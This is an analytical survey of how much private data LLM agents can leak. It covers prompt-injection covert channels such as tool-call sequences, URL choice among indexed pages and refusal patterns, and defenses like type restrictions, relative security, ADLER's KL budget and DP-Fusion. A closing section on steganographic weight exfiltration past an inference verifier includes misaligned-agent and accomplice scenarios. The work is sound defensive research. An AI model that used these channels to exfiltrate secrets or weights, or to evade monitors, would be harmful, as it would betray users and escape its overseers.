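Fides guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of tool calls, the data that reaches public places does not depend on the secret. But the secret may affect which sequence of calls the agent makes, and Costa and colleagues accept that an attacker who sees the sequence can infer "limited information". Their model also leaves out timing and the length of network packets. They rejected noninterference as too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible call after a call that might have read private data.

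A limited leak can still be enough for a theft. If an attacker can watch ten calls, each to one of four tools, there are 4¹⁰ possible sequences, which can carry 20 bits, enough to leak the reset code.

The CaMeL defense has a similar gap. Its planner fixes a program from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted content, and a quarantined model answers questions about that content. An interpreter tags each value with its permitted uses and checks the tags before every tool call. In Dongol's model of CaMeL's normal mode, the program branches on an answer from the quarantined model and sends the attacker a 1 or a 0. Both values pass the check because they are public constants. But an injection can make the answer depend on the user's private notes, and the attacker then learns one bit about them. Twenty such branches would be enough to leak the reset code. CaMeL also has a strict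 mode, which tags values with the conditions that led to them and is designed to close this channel. Refusals can also leak data, because an attacker who can see a blocked request learns its contents despite the block.

An agent can leak private information through what it declines to delete. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, gave an agent a shared page that mixed real private records with invented ones and asked it to clean the page up. The agent refused to delete the real ones. With twenty entries, the attacker could learn up to 20 bits, although the agent had written nothing private. Their defense, FlowSeal, checks every write and share call outside the model's conversation. On a live agent with Gmail and Notion, it cut this leak from 34.7 percent of items under an earlier defense to zero. FlowSeal still relies on a language model to decide whether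 an output reveals a protected record, so there is no proven cap on what can leak.

### Counting the outputs

The evaluator calculates the cap from the number of values an output can take. The table shows how much each type of output could leak to an attacker if the agent used every value as efficiently as possible.

| Output | Possible values | Most bits per output | Outputs needed for the reset code | Outputs needed for the API key |
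|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 20 | 128 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 9 | 56 |
| One of forty working hours | 40 | 5.3 | 4 | 25 |
| Six-digit number | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 | 7 |
| 200 tokens of free text, vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000²⁰⁰ | about 3,300 | 1 | 1 |

The limits hold even if a misaligned agent and its accomplice have agreed on the best possible code. As the last row shows, the method doesn't help with ordinary prose, because a single paragraph can hold 25 API keys. Limiting free text to fewer leaked bits requires other techniques.

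The count has to include every outcome the attacker can distinguish. If a yes-or-no question can also end in an error or no reply, there are four outcomes and the cap is 2 bits. When an output has several fields, their bits add up, so a form with ten five-point ratings can carry 23 bits. An integer of unrestricted length has no cap, and the API key fits into one with 39 digits.

It also matters who sets the format. In Fides, the planner sets it, and a language model makes the planner's decisions. A policy that accepts any fixed list would accept one with a million entries, and a single choice from that list can leak as much as a six-digit number. The policy therefore has to set a maximum list length.

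### Links that somebody has approved in advance

A web address can carry private data to whoever runs the site, so AI companies restrict which addresses an agent may open. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that ChatGPT's agent may open an address automatically only if an independent web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address in public. Otherwise, the agent has to try a different site or the user gets a warning first. OpenAI decided against a simple list of trusted sites partly because many such sites redirect visitors elsewhere.

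This blocks the obvious attack, in which the agent builds an address that contains the secret. But the agent can still choose among existing addresses, and choosing one of k links conveys up to log₂ k bits per request. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security researcher's blog, describes how an attacker would use this, and according to the post, OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges the same trick. An injection can tell the model which letter or digit each of 36 indexed pages stands for, and any sizable website probably has that many. Each request then carries up to 5.2 bits, so 25 requests are enough for the API key. With a thousand indexed pages, the reset code takes two requests.

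Ayush Paul exploited the same weakness in Claude, but here the attacker needs to get the pages indexed beforehand. OpenAI guarantees only that the agent won't quietly leak user data "through the URL itself". That guarantee arguably doesn't cover leaks through the agent's choice among public addresses, since no single address contains anything private.

Embrace The Red suggests forbidding the agent to open the same address twice in a session, or caching pages so that a second request never reaches the site. With 36 pages and no repeats, an attacker who sees only which pages the agent opened can learn at most 36 bits per session. If the attacker also sees the order, the limit is about 140 bits, which is still enough for the API key. An attacker with more pages can learn more, so the designer would also have to limit the number of requests.

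The count covers only addresses the agent opens without asking the user. In some cases, OpenAI shows the user the information a request would transmit and asks for confirmation. If the user agrees, the address can contain anything.

Restricting where an agent can send data, but not what it can send, hardly caps the leak. Willison reported in January 2026 that Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, could by default send web traffic only to a list of permitted domains, which included Anthropic's own API. The security company Prompt Armor showed that an injection could make the agent upload the user's files there with the attacker's API key. The attacker could then download them, so the leak would be as large as the files.

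ChatGPT users at higher risk can switch on Lockdown Mode, which further limits outgoing requests but removes some features. Willison took its existence as a sign that the default settings do not robustly stop a determined attacker.

### Bits coming in and bits going out

Small data types can also protect an agent from what it reads, but this protection is not a cap on leakage. In *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) split an agent in two. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted text, and a privileged agent chooses the actions. The quarantined agent can pass the privileged agent only integers, decimal numbers, Booleans and choices from a fixed list. None of these can express a new instruction, so an injection cannot reach the privileged agent. They call this type-directed privilege separation.

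If at most b bits come in this way, an attacker can select among at most 2ᵇ behaviors of the privileged agent, for a given task and given private data. This doesn't limit how much each behavior reveals. Costa and colleagues mention a format in which the quarantined model picks one of three tasks: schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply, or forward the email. An attacker who controls that choice supplies about 1.6 bits. If the choice is to forward, and there is no other check on the recipient, the agent can send out a whole email.

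The argument for integers depends on their form, not their size. A long integer can encode a paragraph of instructions, but an honest privileged agent has no reason to decode it. If the privileged agent is misaligned, restricting its input does not stop it from sending out what it already knows.

Jacob and colleagues tried the design on three agents:

| Agent | Model | What reaches the privileged agent | Tasks completed, before → after | Attack success rate, before → after |
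|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | Two integers per product review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Meeting scheduler | GPT-4o | A list of time slots | 90% → 91% | 63% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | Claude Sonnet 4 | A file number and line numbers | 49.7% → 14.6% | 94.3% → 0% |

In the shopping test, an attacker planted a review meant to deter the agent from choosing a competitor's product. The quarantined agent scored each review for how strongly it supported the product and how relevant it was, and the privileged agent used the median scores. An attacker can still lower a score, so the design depends on most reviews being honest.

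The bug-fixing agent lost most of its usefulness because the privileged agent no longer saw the description of the bug. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the importance of such descriptions in finding and repairing real bugs. Newer models might do better with a file and a line number, but they would still lack the rest of the information in the description.

Of the three tests, only the scheduler test involved stealing private data. The attacker's emails asked for the whole calendar, and an attack counted as successful if a marker string hidden in the event descriptions appeared in a reply. With the defense in place, the string never appeared. But the scheduler still has to propose times. The simulated week had 63 one-hour slots, so a reply that listed every free slot could reveal up to 63 bits about the calendar and still count as a failed attack. Whether this is a leak depends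 on what the user wanted the scheduler to disclose.

### Counting only what the injection adds

A label policy has the opposite problem because it treats a reply about free hours the same way as a stolen reset code. Both count as private data going to a stranger until somebody writes a rule that allows the calendar to be shared. Relative security, Dongol's comparison of the real agent with one that never obeys untrusted content, derives that rule from the task itself. The reference agent has the same plan as the real one and the same monitor, the program that allows or denies each tool call.

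Write O(a, s) for what the attacker observes when the attacker's input is a and the private data is s, and R(a, s) for the same observation with the reference agent. In simplified form, the agent is relatively secure if, for every pair of possible values s and s′,

$$O(a,s) \neq O(a,s') \text{ for some } a \;\Longrightarrow\; R(a',s) \neq R(a',s') \text{ for some } a'.$$

If an injection lets the attacker tell two values apart, some input without the injection must also let the attacker tell them apart. The injection "send your calendar" meets this requirement because a genuine meeting request gets the same reply, but the injection that asks for the reset code does not.

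Dongol's main positive result, the fence theorem, is that every plan is relatively secure with a fence, whichever content the model treats as an instruction. A fence is a monitor that permanently revokes every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. In the proof, the monitor silently denies each injected call while the plan carries on, so the attacker receives the same messages in the same order as from the reference agent. The injection therefore adds nothing to what those messages reveal, by any measure in bits.

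The assistant's outputs have to be restricted before it reads untrusted text and secrets. If it can still send messages after reading a stranger's email and then the reset code, instructions injected through the email can make it send the code out.

The guarantee holds under several conditions:

- Each injection is a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, which leaves out a misaligned agent that times its actions by the secret or by the monitor's answers.
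- The attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing, and denied calls leave no visible trace.
- All tool calls and all untrusted content pass through the monitor, and a trusted program carries out the plan.
- No tool returns content that the attacker chose after seeing the agent's request, as a search engine run by the attacker could.

Meeting the theorem's conditions makes an assistant less useful, because with a fence around its sending tool it can't answer the email it has just read. Relative security does not measure this loss, since the reference agent can't answer either, so a monitor that denied every call would satisfy it.

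Requiring the owner to approve each reply is more practical. If the approval covers only the use of the sending tool, an injected call can use it before the intended reply does and send the reset code. Approving the exact text prevents that but leaves the timing leak described earlier, in which a reply that matches the secret arrives one step early. An attacker who can time the agent can therefore test one guess with each approved reply, and could choose the guess by asking the owner to confirm, for example, "order number 482913". Finding one code among a million this way would be very slow, but a single approved reply is enough to reveal a secret that can only be "yes" or "no".

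### What an excess-leakage figure would need

Dongol used a computer proof assistant to check 25 example agents. Each result is a verdict, and measuring quantities is explicitly out of scope. An agent that leaks one guess per reply through timing gets the same verdict as one that mails out the whole code, although the first leaks at most 1 bit per reply and the second leaks 19.9 bits.

The evaluator has to calculate the excess separately for each secret, by subtracting what the reference agent leaks from what the real agent leaks. Subtracting totals can hide a leak. In one of Dongol's examples, the monitor allows the assistant a single message. The injection makes the assistant send the reset code first, so the planned reply about the calendar never goes out. If the calendar covers forty hours, the reference agent can leak up to 40 bits and the injected agent 19.9, so the difference in totals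 is about minus 20 bits even though the attacker has the code. For the reset code alone, the excess is 19.9 minus 0, or 19.9 bits.

The evaluator must also specify what the attacker may ask the reference agent. Suppose the agent's task is to tell anyone whether their guess at the code is right, and an injection makes it send the code itself. Relative security accepts this agent because, for any two codes, some guess would tell them apart. But the answer to one guess reveals at most 1 bit, while the injection reveals all 19.9. Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, rejects this agent because it requires the reference agent's input to depend only on the attacker's input, not on the secret. A figure for excess leakage would need the same restriction and a stated number of attempts.

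Another of Dongol's theorems applies when, for any given input from the attacker, everything the reference agent reveals depends only on some summary of the private data, such as which of forty hours are free. A relatively secure agent then reveals nothing beyond that summary either. Dongol doesn't calculate a limit in bits, but this summary has 2⁴⁰ possible values, so the agent can leak at most 40 bits per run for a given input, and none of them about the reset code.

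That excess figure would miss some leaks because of a gap in the definition. When timing is left out, Dongol compares only runs in which the same number of messages reaches the attacker between consecutive reads. An injection could make the agent open a permitted page if a secret bit is 0 and a forbidden one if it is 1. The attacker would see a request only if the bit is 0 and so learn the full bit, but the definition never compares these two runs. To include this leak, the excess figure would have to count them as different observations.

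It would also need a reference agent as a baseline. Dongol's framework covers agents that fix their plan before they read anything untrusted. Many agents instead choose each step based on what they have just read, so they have no fixed plan to run with the injections ignored. An evaluator could rerun the task with the injected text deleted, but a model's behavior varies between runs anyway, so the evaluator would have to separate that variation from the leak.

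## Can a free-text answer be held to a proven leakage budget?

Yes, but the budgets tested so far are either too loose to protect a short secret or so tight that the answer makes little use of the private data. A defense can set such a budget by limiting how far the private data shifts the probability of each token. Counting possible outputs gives no useful limit for prose.

Telling a model to keep a secret isn't enough to prevent a leak. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models had several numbers of the same length in their context and an instruction to keep one of them private. A decoder recovered the protected number from the models' answers far more often than chance, but did not do so for the other numbers. The suspected reason is that a model avoids writing the protected number, which lets the decoder identify it.

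### How ADLER writes an answer

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes ADLER, a method for getting a cloud model's help with a private document without uploading it. A small model on the user's device, the client, reads the document. The cloud model receives only a user-approved *public view*, such as the question alone, and the answer as the client writes it.

The cloud proposes a continuation of the answer and sends the probabilities of the 64 most likely tokens at each position. The client draws every token itself. When the client's token differs from the cloud's, the client sends back the answer so far, and the cloud continues from there. The client never sends rejected drafts, which can carry secrets to the cloud in other designs. The cloud therefore learns nothing about the document beyond the public view and what the answer reveals.

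To limit what the answer reveals, the client starts from a *public reference*, p̃, which is a distribution over the next token built only from the cloud's reply. It then gives each token x a score s(x). In the math tests below, the score depends on how much likelier the small model finds the token with the document than without it. The client draws the token from a tilted distribution,

$$\mu(x) \propto \tilde p(x)\,e^{\lambda s(x)},$$

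where λ runs from 0 (no influence from the document) to 1.

Suppose the user asks whether they can afford a $5,000 transfer. The cloud doesn't have the bank statement, so the reference gives "Yes" a probability of 0.2, "No" 0.2 and "It depends" 0.6. If the statement multiplies the weight of "Yes" by eight, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.08 and 0.25.

A ledger on the client charges for this shift using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities:

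$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\tilde p) = \sum_x \mu(x)\,\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{\tilde p(x)}.$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The shift toward "Yes" uses 0.51 nats of the budget, whichever word the client then draws. At each token, the client uses the largest λ that the remaining budget allows, then subtracts the nats used. Once the budget runs out, λ stays at 0 and the client draws the rest of the answer from the public reference.

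A six-digit reset code has an entropy of ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. Suppose the client writes it one digit at a time, the reference treats all digits as equally likely, and the small model gives each correct digit a probability of 1. The first digit uses 2.3 nats of a 4-nat budget. The remaining 1.7 nats are enough to give the correct second digit a probability of 0.89. The last four digits are random, so the answer contains a plausible code that is right about one time in 11,000.

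*Only Pay What You Must Spend* (2026) uses a similar fallback for systems that look up private documents. If a private token would exceed the query's budget, the system writes the public one.

### What the ledger theorem guarantees

Yuan and colleagues prove that for every private document and every strategy of the cloud, including a malicious one,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{document}}\,\|\,P_{\text{reference}}) \le \beta.$$

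Here β is the budget, the first distribution is over everything the cloud receives, and the second is over what it would receive if λ were always 0. The proof uses the equality between the divergence of a whole answer and the expected sum of its tokens' divergences. The ledger keeps that sum below β whichever tokens the client draws, and the messages to the cloud reveal nothing beyond what the answer reveals.

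The Shannon leakage is therefore at most β nats, so a 4-nat budget allows at most 5.8 bits per answer. Budgets add up over several answers about the same document, so Yuan and colleagues recommend keeping one ledger per document.

The theorem also limits guessing. If the secret has m equally likely values given the public view, the chance x of guessing it from the answer must satisfy

$$x\ln(xm) + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-1/m} \le \beta.$$

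For the reset code and a 4-nat budget, the largest solution is about 0.336, which makes the first term 0.336 × ln 336,000 = 4.28 and the second −0.27. So the guarantee allows an attacker up to a 0.34 chance of guessing the code, compared with one in a million without the answer. This bound is much worse than one in 11,000 because the theorem covers every way of using the budget, not just the digit-by-digit one.

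### Why the kind of budget matters as much as its size

A limit on the average permits a system that reveals the whole code about a third of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference. Each full disclosure counts for nearly 13 nats, but the average is only about 4. Smith's all-or-nothing program, which printed a whole key one time in eight, illustrates the same weakness.

A worst-case limit rules this out. Suppose no answer may be more than e⁴, or 54.6, times as likely with the document as under the reference. For each possible code, the attacker is then at most 54.6 times as likely to name it when it is the true code as under the reference. The reference doesn't depend on the code, so under it the attacker's chance of naming the true code, averaged over a million codes, is one in a million. The attacker therefore succeeds with a probability of at most 54.6 / 1,000,000, or about 0.000055.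 An average limit of the same size, 4 nats, allows a success rate about 6,000 times as high.

The worst-case limit caps min-entropy leakage at 5.8 bits, while the average limit caps Shannon leakage at 5.8 bits but allows 18.4 bits of min-entropy leakage. Under an average limit of 4 nats (5.8 bits), an attacker can still guess a 128-bit API key nearly 5 percent of the time.

There are intermediate kinds of limit, based on a family of measures called Rényi divergences. KL takes the average of the log ratio, the divergence of order 2 takes the log of the average ratio, and the worst-case limit takes the log of the largest ratio. For the six-digit code they compare as follows:

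| Kind of limit | Highest chance of a correct guess at 4 nats | Budget that holds the chance to 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average (KL) | 0.34 | 0.006 nats |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.007 | 0.69 nats |
| Worst case | 0.000055 | 6.9 nats |

An evaluator who reads "4 nats" can't tell whether the code is safe without knowing what kind of limit it is. ADLER's ledger also works with Rényi orders above 1, but Yuan and colleagues ran their experiments with KL and note that higher orders would make the answers less useful.

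### Testing the ledger with planted secrets

Yuan and colleagues hid a random six-digit code in each of 96 documents and asked for the code directly in half of them. ADLER wrote the code in 46 of 48 answers without a budget, and in none with a budget of 4 or 16 nats. The complete code did not reach the cloud outside the answer in any configuration. Yuan and colleagues could also reconstruct all 57,372 recorded message histories from the public view, the answer and the cloud's replies.

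The result at 16 nats is only an observation. The code contains 13.8 nats, so a 16-nat budget is large enough to leak all of it, and the theorem gives no protection. The audit also didn't include an attacker trying to make the client use its budget on the code.

### What a budget costs in usefulness

Yuan and colleagues tested usefulness mainly on 300 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They replaced every number in the cloud's copy with a placeholder, so the cloud could work out the method but not the result. The cloud model had 7 billion parameters, and the client model in the table had half a billion. The rows for 32 and 64 nats come from a single run, and the others are averages over three.

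| Method | Average charge per answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud alone, numbers masked | none | 2% |
| ADLER, 16-nat budget | 16 nats | 2% |
| ADLER, 32-nat budget | 32 nats | 7% |
| ADLER, 64-nat budget | 59 nats | 53% |
| ADLER, no limit | 72 nats | 83% |
| Client alone | none | 41% |
| Program written by the cloud, run by the client | none | 69% |
| Full problem uploaded | not limited | 92% |

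With no limit on leakage, ADLER doubles the small model's accuracy from 0.41 to 0.83. A client with 1.5 billion parameters rises from 0.67 to 0.85 and uses fewer nats, 52 on average. But budgets of 16 nats or less give almost no benefit over using the cloud alone. A 32-nat budget is worse than not using the cloud at all, because once it runs out, the client reverts to following a model that doesn't have the numbers.

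The number of nats counted against the budget can be much larger than the actual leak. Three random two-digit numbers contain only 13.5 nats, so no answer can reveal 72 nats about them. The public reference tends to write placeholders, and shifting it to digits uses nats whatever the digits are. Numerals accounted for only 30 percent of the nats the smaller client used. A better reference might therefore allow the same answers with fewer nats.

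A budget does less damage to short answers about private documents. Without a limit, the median answer used 10 nats, and two thirds used at most 16. On the MuSiQue benchmark, with only the question public, the score was 0.157 with a 16-nat budget and 0.158 without one, compared with 0.097 for the cloud alone. However, uploading the document raised the score to 0.354. A 16-nat budget is also still too large to protect a reset code.

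For the math problems, the program is a strong alternative. The cloud writes it from the masked problem, and the client runs it offline on the real numbers, so nothing private leaves the device. ADLER scores 14 percentage points higher, but the lower score is probably acceptable for anyone with a secret to protect. The program only works if the task is a calculation that the cloud can describe without the data.

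### Differential privacy for generated text

Differential privacy comes closer to a worst-case limit. It requires that the probability of any set of outputs with the private data be at most e^ε times its probability without the data, plus a small allowance δ. An attacker's chance of guessing one of m equally likely values is then at most e^ε/m + δ.

*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a model that paraphrases a sensitive document. A tagger marks the private words. The model computes the next token's probabilities with and without them, and the system mixes the two distributions, giving the one computed with the private words as much weight as a limit on the Rényi divergence of order 2 allows. Adding up the limits over up to 900 tokens gave an ε between 16 and 66, with δ set to 0.001.

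Those values give no guarantee for a reset code, because e¹⁶ is already 8.9 million and there are only a million possible codes. For a 128-bit API key, even an ε of 66 limits the attacker's chance of success to about 1 in 1,000, and nearly all of that comes from δ.

The measured protection was much better than the guarantee. Thareja and colleagues had attackers pick the true private words from five candidates, so blind guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. The best attack succeeded 63 percent of the time on ordinary paraphrases and 27 to 31 percent with DP-Fusion. But deleting the private words lowered the success rate to 29 percent, and the text was nearly as faithful to the original.

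On medical case reports, where more than half of the text was private, DP-Fusion had a clearer advantage. At its loosest setting, the paraphrases were almost as close to the originals as unprotected ones, and the average attack success rate fell from 69 to 17 percent. But each token adds 20 to ε at that setting, so the low success rate is a test result without a meaningful guarantee.

The guarantee also covers only the words the tagger marks. When Thareja and colleagues replaced human labels with an automatic tagger, average attack success on court documents rose from 27 to 38 percent.

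Even a tiny leakage budget may not protect the text an evaluator cares about. In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) protect a model's training records with a proven limit of b nats per token, or bT nats over T tokens. With b at 2⁻³², a million tokens reveal at most about 0.0002 nats about which training set the system used, and an attacker guessing whether that set included a given record is right at most 51.08 percent of the time. Yet the system reproduced a planted string that its models had memorized. The limit covers only what an attacker can infer about which training set was used. It doesn't cover the content of the output or an inbox that an agent reads while working.

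### Budgets that add up estimates

Some systems enforce a cumulative budget without proving that the leakage they count is at least the actual leakage. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) controls messages between cooperating agents. For each task, the application supplies a list of possible disclosures. For a scheduling agent, these might be the owner's full reasons for being busy, a redacted summary, or just one free slot. MNC sends the least risky message that is sufficient for the task. One version also adds up how much each message increases the estimated risk, given everything sent before, and refuses any message that would push the total over the budget B.

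MNC's budget is a score, not a formal limit on information. The risk estimate can come from hand-written rules or a trained model, and no theorem converts B into bits or a probability of guessing. Xu and colleagues say their measurements do not establish a universal privacy guarantee.

The score did track leakage in their tests. Access to the internal messages raised the best of five attackers' accuracy by 1.2 percentage points at a budget B of 0.1, by 4.8 points at 1.0, and by 6.2 points at 2.0. Task success rose from 42 percent at 0.1 to 57 percent at 1.0, but the agents completed no more tasks at 2.0 than at 1.0.

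*OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) measures each disclosure in bits of min-entropy leakage, which makes its budget easier to interpret. It estimates that leakage from how well two language models could infer the secret. The total of the estimates provably never exceeds the budget, but the actual leakage could if the estimates are too low. When Xie and Li tried two stronger models, 7.9 percent of the disclosures leaked more than estimated, usually by a small amount.

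### Which limits survive a prompt injection

ADLER's theorem covers every possible document, including one that contains injected instructions. An injection could make the small model push the reset code into the answer as strongly as possible, but the ledger would count that leakage against the budget and stop it at the limit. The same applies if the small model is misaligned. The limit also covers a stranger who reads the answer and otherwise knows only the public view. Still, with an average budget of 4 nats, the guarantee allows a one-in-three chance of leaking the code. With 16 nats there is no guarantee, and an injection could tell the model to write the code before other text uses up the budget.

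DP-Fusion's limit also holds when the attacker chooses the query, as long as the tagger has marked every copy of the secret. Thareja and colleagues also tried marking untrusted passages instead of private ones. With tight settings, none of 1,000 injections made the model repeat a planted phrase, compared with 51 percent without the defense. Marking untrusted passages limits an injection's influence on the model but doesn't limit how much private data can leak.

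The total leakage that OCELOT counts stays within its budget even if an injection takes over the model that labels private data, because ordinary code decides how much to count and treats unlabeled data as high risk. The actual leakage is not guaranteed to stay within the budget. In tests, 1.7 percent of attacks designed to hide or mislabel private data got past the checks. MNC's monitor can still stop an injected agent from forwarding a message to a forbidden recipient, but its risk score may miss an encoding that is new to the estimator.

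All four defenses need uncompromised software to enforce them. ADLER's client has to keep the ledger, sample the tokens and send nothing else. The ledger doesn't count what the public view or timing reveals, or what leaves through web requests if the small model can also open web pages. An attacker who controls the client's software can read the document directly and send it anywhere, whatever the budget.

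## How much can leave when the attacker controls the inference server?

Suppose a service sends a terabyte of text a day, and an attacker who controls its servers wants to copy out a terabyte of model weights. A published defense limits the attacker to about 5 gigabytes a day, so the theft takes more than 200 days instead of one. That daily limit is still far more than an attacker needs to leak an API key, and the defense does not stop a misaligned model from putting the data into its own answers.

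*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers an attacker who has taken over an inference server, the machine that runs a model and returns its answers. The weights are already on that server, and the attacker has to get them to an accomplice outside, who only needs to be a customer. The company can close or slow most routes out of its data center, but it can't block the model's answers, because sending them is the purpose of the service. The attacker can therefore hide data in answers that look ordinary, a practice called steganography. Filters that look for strange text don't prevent this, since a capable attacker can keep the text natural.

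The defense proposed by Rinberg and colleagues leaves theft possible but is meant to force the attacker to choose between sending data fast enough to get caught and sending it so slowly that the weights are out of date by the time the copy is complete.

### The security game

They define the problem as a game, in which random bits stand in for the weights:

1. The attacker prepares two programs, one for the server and one for the accomplice.
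2. The game draws n random bits as the secret, and a random seed for the model.
3. The server program sees the secret and the seed, and writes an answer of at most ℓ tokens.
4. A checking program, the warden, sees the seed and the answer. If it flags the answer, the attacker loses.
5. The accomplice's program reads the answer and tries to reconstruct all n bits. In the harder version for the defender, it also knows the seed.

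Two numbers describe a defense in this game. The first is how often the warden flags an honest answer. The second is how much more often the attacker wins than by blind guessing, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

### Rerunning the model

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a sampler then picks one at random. One common sampler adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone who repeats the calculation with the same weights, prompt, settings and seed should get the same token.

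In this defense, a trusted system logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server takes a random sample of the logged answers, runs them through a trusted copy of the model, and flags tokens that the honest model was unlikely to produce with that seed. The verifier feeds in each complete answer and scores every position in one pass, which typically processes 3 to 10 times as many tokens per second as generating the answer would.

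Checking a small random sample of answers is enough to catch a large theft, but it protects a small secret poorly. If one answer in a hundred carries hidden data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99 percent chance of including at least one that does. But if the verifier checks one answer in a thousand, an attacker can write the 128-bit API key undisguised in a single answer and escape the check 99.9 percent of the time. The limits below apply to answers that the verifier checks, so they protect the weights only because stealing them takes a huge number of answers.

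### What hardware noise leaves open

If every rerun matched exactly, an attacker couldn't change any token of a checked answer without getting caught, so the hidden channel would carry nothing. But reruns differ slightly because computers round numbers. Rounding can make (a + b) + c differ slightly from a + (b + c), and a server may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling. When two tokens have nearly the same total, the difference can change which one the server picks.

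Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times and merged the answers into a tree that branches wherever they differ. About 95 percent of the points in the tree had one continuation and about 5 percent had two. With Llama-3.1-8B on a machine they controlled, 99.8 percent of the points had one continuation.

The verifier has to accept this variation, or it would constantly flag honest answers. An attacker who wants to avoid a flag can choose only among tokens that noise could plausibly have produced, so the amount of honest variation determines how much information the attacker can hide in the output.

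### From a detection threshold to a limit in bits

Theorem 5.1 turns the verifier's threshold into a limit on leakage. Let P be the probability that the honest model produces a given answer with the logged seed, where hardware noise is the only source of chance. The verifier flags an answer of ℓ tokens if −log₂ P, its surprisal, comes to τ bits per token or more. An answer that passes therefore has

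$$P > 2^{-\ell\tau}.$$

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so fewer than 2^(ℓτ) answers can pass. An attacker who must pick one of them can leak at most ℓτ bits. With a threshold of 0.1 bits per token, for instance, a 500-token answer can leak at most 50 bits.

The same argument limits a yes-or-no output to one bit, and it gives a min-entropy capacity. It holds even if the accomplice knows the seed and the model's exact probabilities. In the game, the attacker's chance of leaking all n bits is at most 2^(ℓτ−n). For the API key and one 500-token answer, this limit is 2⁻⁷⁸, but three such answers have enough capacity for the whole key.

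The theorem also gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, but this limit is useless at practical thresholds. It stays above 100 percent unless τ exceeds about 16 bits, the amount needed to specify any token in the vocabulary. The operator therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate.

To measure the leakage limit, Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely each token is under hardware noise and count the acceptable ones at every position. If A_t is the set of acceptable tokens at position t, the answer can carry at most

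$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t| \text{ bits}.$$

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, the likelihood estimate wrongly rated about 0.1 percent of correctly sampled tokens as maximally suspicious. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second test based on the model's raw scores. In their main results, an unlikely token counts as *suspicious* if it is among the top eight, where it can carry at most 3 bits, and as *dangerous* if it ranks lower.

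### Two tighter limits if the accomplice lacks the seed

The other two theorems assume that the accomplice doesn't know the seed. They use a simplified model in which each position independently has q acceptable tokens with probability p, and otherwise only one. Rinberg and colleagues suggest p = 0.02 and q = 2 based on their experiments, which means that one position in fifty has two acceptable tokens.

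Theorem 5.3 limits the leak to (p + δ) log₂ q bits per token, where δ is a safety margin. With the suggested values, this is 0.02 bits per token plus the margin, or a little over 10 bits in a 500-token answer. The theorem requires a seed with more bits than the answer can carry, and randomness for each token that depends on the text so far. It also assumes that the server can try only a limited number of continuations, because a server with unlimited time could search for an answer with unusually many choices. The operator can enforce this limit by requiring the server to produce tokens at a minimum speed.

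Theorem 5.2 makes the stronger assumption that a trusted system releases the randomness for each token only after the server has committed to the previous one, so the server can't look ahead. This should give the tightest limit of the three, but the printed formula gives 0.86 bits per token at the suggested values, about forty times as much as Theorem 5.3. The result is too high because the formula treats tokens outside the attacker's control as always wrong, when they are random. If 98 percent of a message's bits were wrong, the accomplice could easily read it by flipping every bit. If the uncontrolled tokens look like fair coin tosses to the accomplice, the capacity is only about 0.0003 bits per token.

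Both theorems depend on p and q, which come from ordinary prompts. The attacker may also control the prompts, and Rinberg and colleagues leave open how many extra choices a carefully chosen prompt could create.

### Two hundred days for a terabyte

Rinberg and colleagues tested the verifier on four open models, using 500 prompts from real chat conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attacker could use less than 0.5 percent of the tokens' capacity to carry information. A token can carry at most about 16 bits, so the attacker could leak less than about 0.08 bits per token, or 40 bits in a 500-token answer.

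The paper's example is a 1 TB model on a service with "1000Gb" of traffic per day. Literally, "Gb" means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is 125 gigabytes, so an unrestricted theft would take eight days. The paper's starting figure is about one day, which is correct only if the unit is gigabytes. The attacker can then use 0.5 percent of the traffic, or 5 gigabytes a day, and needs 200 days. This estimate is cautious because it applies the percentage to bytes of text. If a token takes up about four bytes, a terabyte of text contains 250 billion tokens, which at 0.08 bits each can carry only 2.5 gigabytes a day.

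An attacker can also compress the weights before sending them. Brown and Mazeika reported in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (2024) that attackers could make stolen weights up to 16 times smaller with little loss, which would cut a 200-day theft to 12.5 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) estimates that advanced compression could shorten theft from months to days. Any estimate of how long theft takes therefore needs a stated assumption about compression.

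### False alarms and patient attackers

The false-positive rate of the Qwen3 result is unclear because the paper's abstract gives it as below 10⁻² (1 percent), while the body gives 10⁻² percent (one honest token in 10,000). A 500-token answer would contain an average of five false alarms at the higher rate, compared with one in every twenty such answers at the lower rate.

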